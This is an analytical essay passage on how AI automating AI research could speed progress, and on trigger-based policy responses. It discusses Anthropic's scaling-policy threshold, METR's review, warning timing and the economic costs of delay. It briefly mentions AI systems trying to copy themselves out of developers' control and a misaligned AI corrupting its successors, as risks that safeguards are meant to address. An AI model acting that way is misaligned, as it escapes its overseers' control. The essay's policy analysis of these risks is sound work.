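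Measurement is useful on both sides of the threshold because it would also reveal a temporary speed-up. It could also make agreements between companies easier. Eth and Davidson argue that developers and governments will cooperate more readily if each can check that nobody else is about to pull far ahead. They add that these checks can't rely on trust, because software progress is hard for outsiders to observe.

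Disclosure also addresses a weakness in current proposals, many of which apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, a developer could match a regulated model after 26 months with about a fiftieth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover the new model. Eth and Davidson therefore want regulators to track companies' research progress and test the most powerful systems that companies use internally.

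Other preparations are worth making because a government or company can easily undo them. If progress slows, a company can stop logging its AI agents' work, and a government can leave emergency powers unused. A permanent ban on a research method is harder to reverse, since it might take years to repeal and the researchers may have moved to other work by then.

Stricter measures could wait for a trigger. Eth and Davidson propose that companies agree not to build systems that would push the whole field's software progress past some limit, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have specific protections in place. These include security that can withstand state hackers and AI systems trying to copy themselves out, safeguards against a misaligned AI corrupting its successors, and outside approval for high-stakes decisions.

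### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already has a commitment of this type. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. The first is having models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to automation.

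Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without one over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

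Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Twice that progress would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, software efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, three times its usual number of doublings.

None of these conditions requires r to be above 1, because more chips and growing automation can speed up progress for a while even if it isn't. The threshold is therefore a test of how fast progress is, combined with a forecast that it will keep getting faster.

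A test based on pace can also give an earlier warning than one based on full automation. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

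Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models more systematically for dangerous goals, and publish the findings for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the roadmap for this work among the company's commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

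These plans are more like the example's precaution that costs 1 than the one that costs 6. Anthropic also lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take at this threshold. For example, developers would have to show that even the best-resourced states couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures on its own, and it has promised to follow them only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

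### Whether a trigger would come in time

In the software model, the growth rate after time t is g/(1 − εgt), and the denominator falls linearly from 1 at the start to 0 at the singularity. A trigger set at M times the initial growth rate therefore always leaves 1/M of the original time to the singularity. The table assumes that β is 1 and that software initially doubles every 4.5 months.

| r | Months to the singularity | Months left when the pace has doubled | Months left when the pace is five times as fast |
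|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 130 | 65 | 26 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 1.39 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Developers have to collect and analyse the data within the remaining time. An eleven-week assessment, like METR's at Anthropic, would take up most of the three months that a fivefold trigger leaves if r is 1.39. The switch to AI researchers could also take progress past both triggers at once, since Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the initial speed-up is eightfold.

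In its filings, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Zinner reports, the company added that this had already occurred.

The events of the summer show how unclear it can be when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before Anthropic announced it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, and most of the researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. In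 early November, Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, took the published findings to show that Anthropic was already past it.

Counting expected acceleration shortens the delay, because a company can act before faster progress appears in its models' test scores. But outsiders can check an observed speed-up more easily than a forecast. METR had to leave out material that Anthropic redacted, including forecasts of how future models would perform. A company that decides for itself what it expects could also put off the decision when acting would be expensive.

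The example shows how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose monitoring costs half a unit. If an explosion begins, monitoring gives enough warning with probability q, and the government then takes the precaution that costs 6. If the warning comes too late, the full damage of 12 follows. Waiting for a warning is better than either acting now or doing nothing if q is above these values:

| Probability of an explosion | Best choice without monitoring | Minimum chance of a timely warning |
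|---|---|---|
| 41% | do nothing | 20% |
| 56% | act now | 36% |
| 72% | act now | 73% |

If false alarms trigger the precaution in a fifth of the cases where progress would have faded, the minimum requirement at 56% rises from 36% to 52%. Waiting is therefore most attractive to people who think an explosion is fairly unlikely, since those who think it likely need a trigger that works most of the time. Eth and Davidson warn that by the time clear signs appear, it may be too late to put safeguards in place.

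### The cost of acting early

The strongest reason not to restrict AI early is the growth that society would give up. Suppose growth would be 2% a year without AI, and a restriction delays faster growth by one year. If AI would have raised growth to 2.5%, output in each later year is about 0.5% lower than it would have been. If AI would have raised growth to 4.5%, in the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider most likely, the loss is about 2.4%. If AI would have raised growth to 30%, the loss is about 22%.

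A delay therefore costs the most when growth explodes, which is also when a precaution is most useful. The example did not reflect this, because the precaution had the same cost in both cases. If the precaution costs 1 unit when progress fades and 6 when progress explodes, the break-even probability rises from 8% to 14%. If the growth given up in an explosion were worth as much as the damage prevented, the precaution would never be worth taking.

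How much that growth is worth depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones considers AI that makes incomes grow 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile until that ratio rises to 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

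The ratio rises with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, as with logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 33%. If extra income loses value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes are up 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

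With logarithmic utility, a singularity that made income infinite would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, but with the faster decline in the value of extra income, even instant infinite income would justify a risk of at most one in seven. People who value income this way therefore lose relatively little from a precaution that rules out a singularity. They may accept more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra income does.

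Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward. An attacker may need to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, delaying AI briefly early on would give up little growth and reduce a risk that already exists.

Restrictions can also backfire if they apply to only some developers. Anthropic once promised to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever others did. It dropped that approach because the companies with the weakest protections could then set the pace of development, and more careful companies could lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. This is a reason for one company to avoid burdensome precautions when acting alone, but not a reason to avoid rules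 that cover every leading developer or preparations that take little effort.

### Whether 1 is the right line

Tadepalli proposes capping efficiency returns at 1. An explosion in his model requires returns above 1, so the cap would prevent one however fast AI's capabilities improved. He calculates that returns would have to fall by only about 6% from his central estimate of 1.07. They would have to fall by about 60% from 2.52, the top of his 95% interval.

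The small cut would do little in the near term. With β = 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, software becomes 55 times as efficient after about 23 months if r is 1.07, and after 26 months if r is 1. The cap would rule out a singularity almost eight years away, but it would give society only three more months to prepare for this level of efficiency.

Many of the dangers of AI that improves AI depend on the pace of progress and don't require it to keep accelerating. Ord lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and public understanding. Each new model could be so much better than the last that society never learns from the mistakes of intermediate ones. The leading developer could also end up far ahead in capability of a rival only months behind. A large temporary speed-up could cause all of these problems even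 with r below 1. Some of the restrictions Ord mentions, such as a monthly limit on capability gains, would apply on either side of the threshold.

The example changes if the damage depends on the pace of AI progress. Suppose the loss of 12 units occurs whenever at least three years of progress happen within one year, and that this happens in 90% of explosions and a third of the cases where progress fades. The forecasters who put the chance of an explosion at 41% and 72% would then put the chance of damage at 57% and 74%. Both would now take the precaution that costs 6 units, although they still disagree about r.

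The returns to research would still affect how long the precautions have to last. If r is below 1, progress slows after the initial burst, and safeguards designed for that burst could catch up. If r is above 1, a safety team of fixed size would fall further behind each month, so the safeguards would have to improve as fast as the systems they cover. Pausing chip purchases wouldn't give immediate relief in either case. Eth and Davidson estimate that even if progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually dwindled, AI systems that can already do all AI research could keep improving at roughly today's overall pace for about a year.
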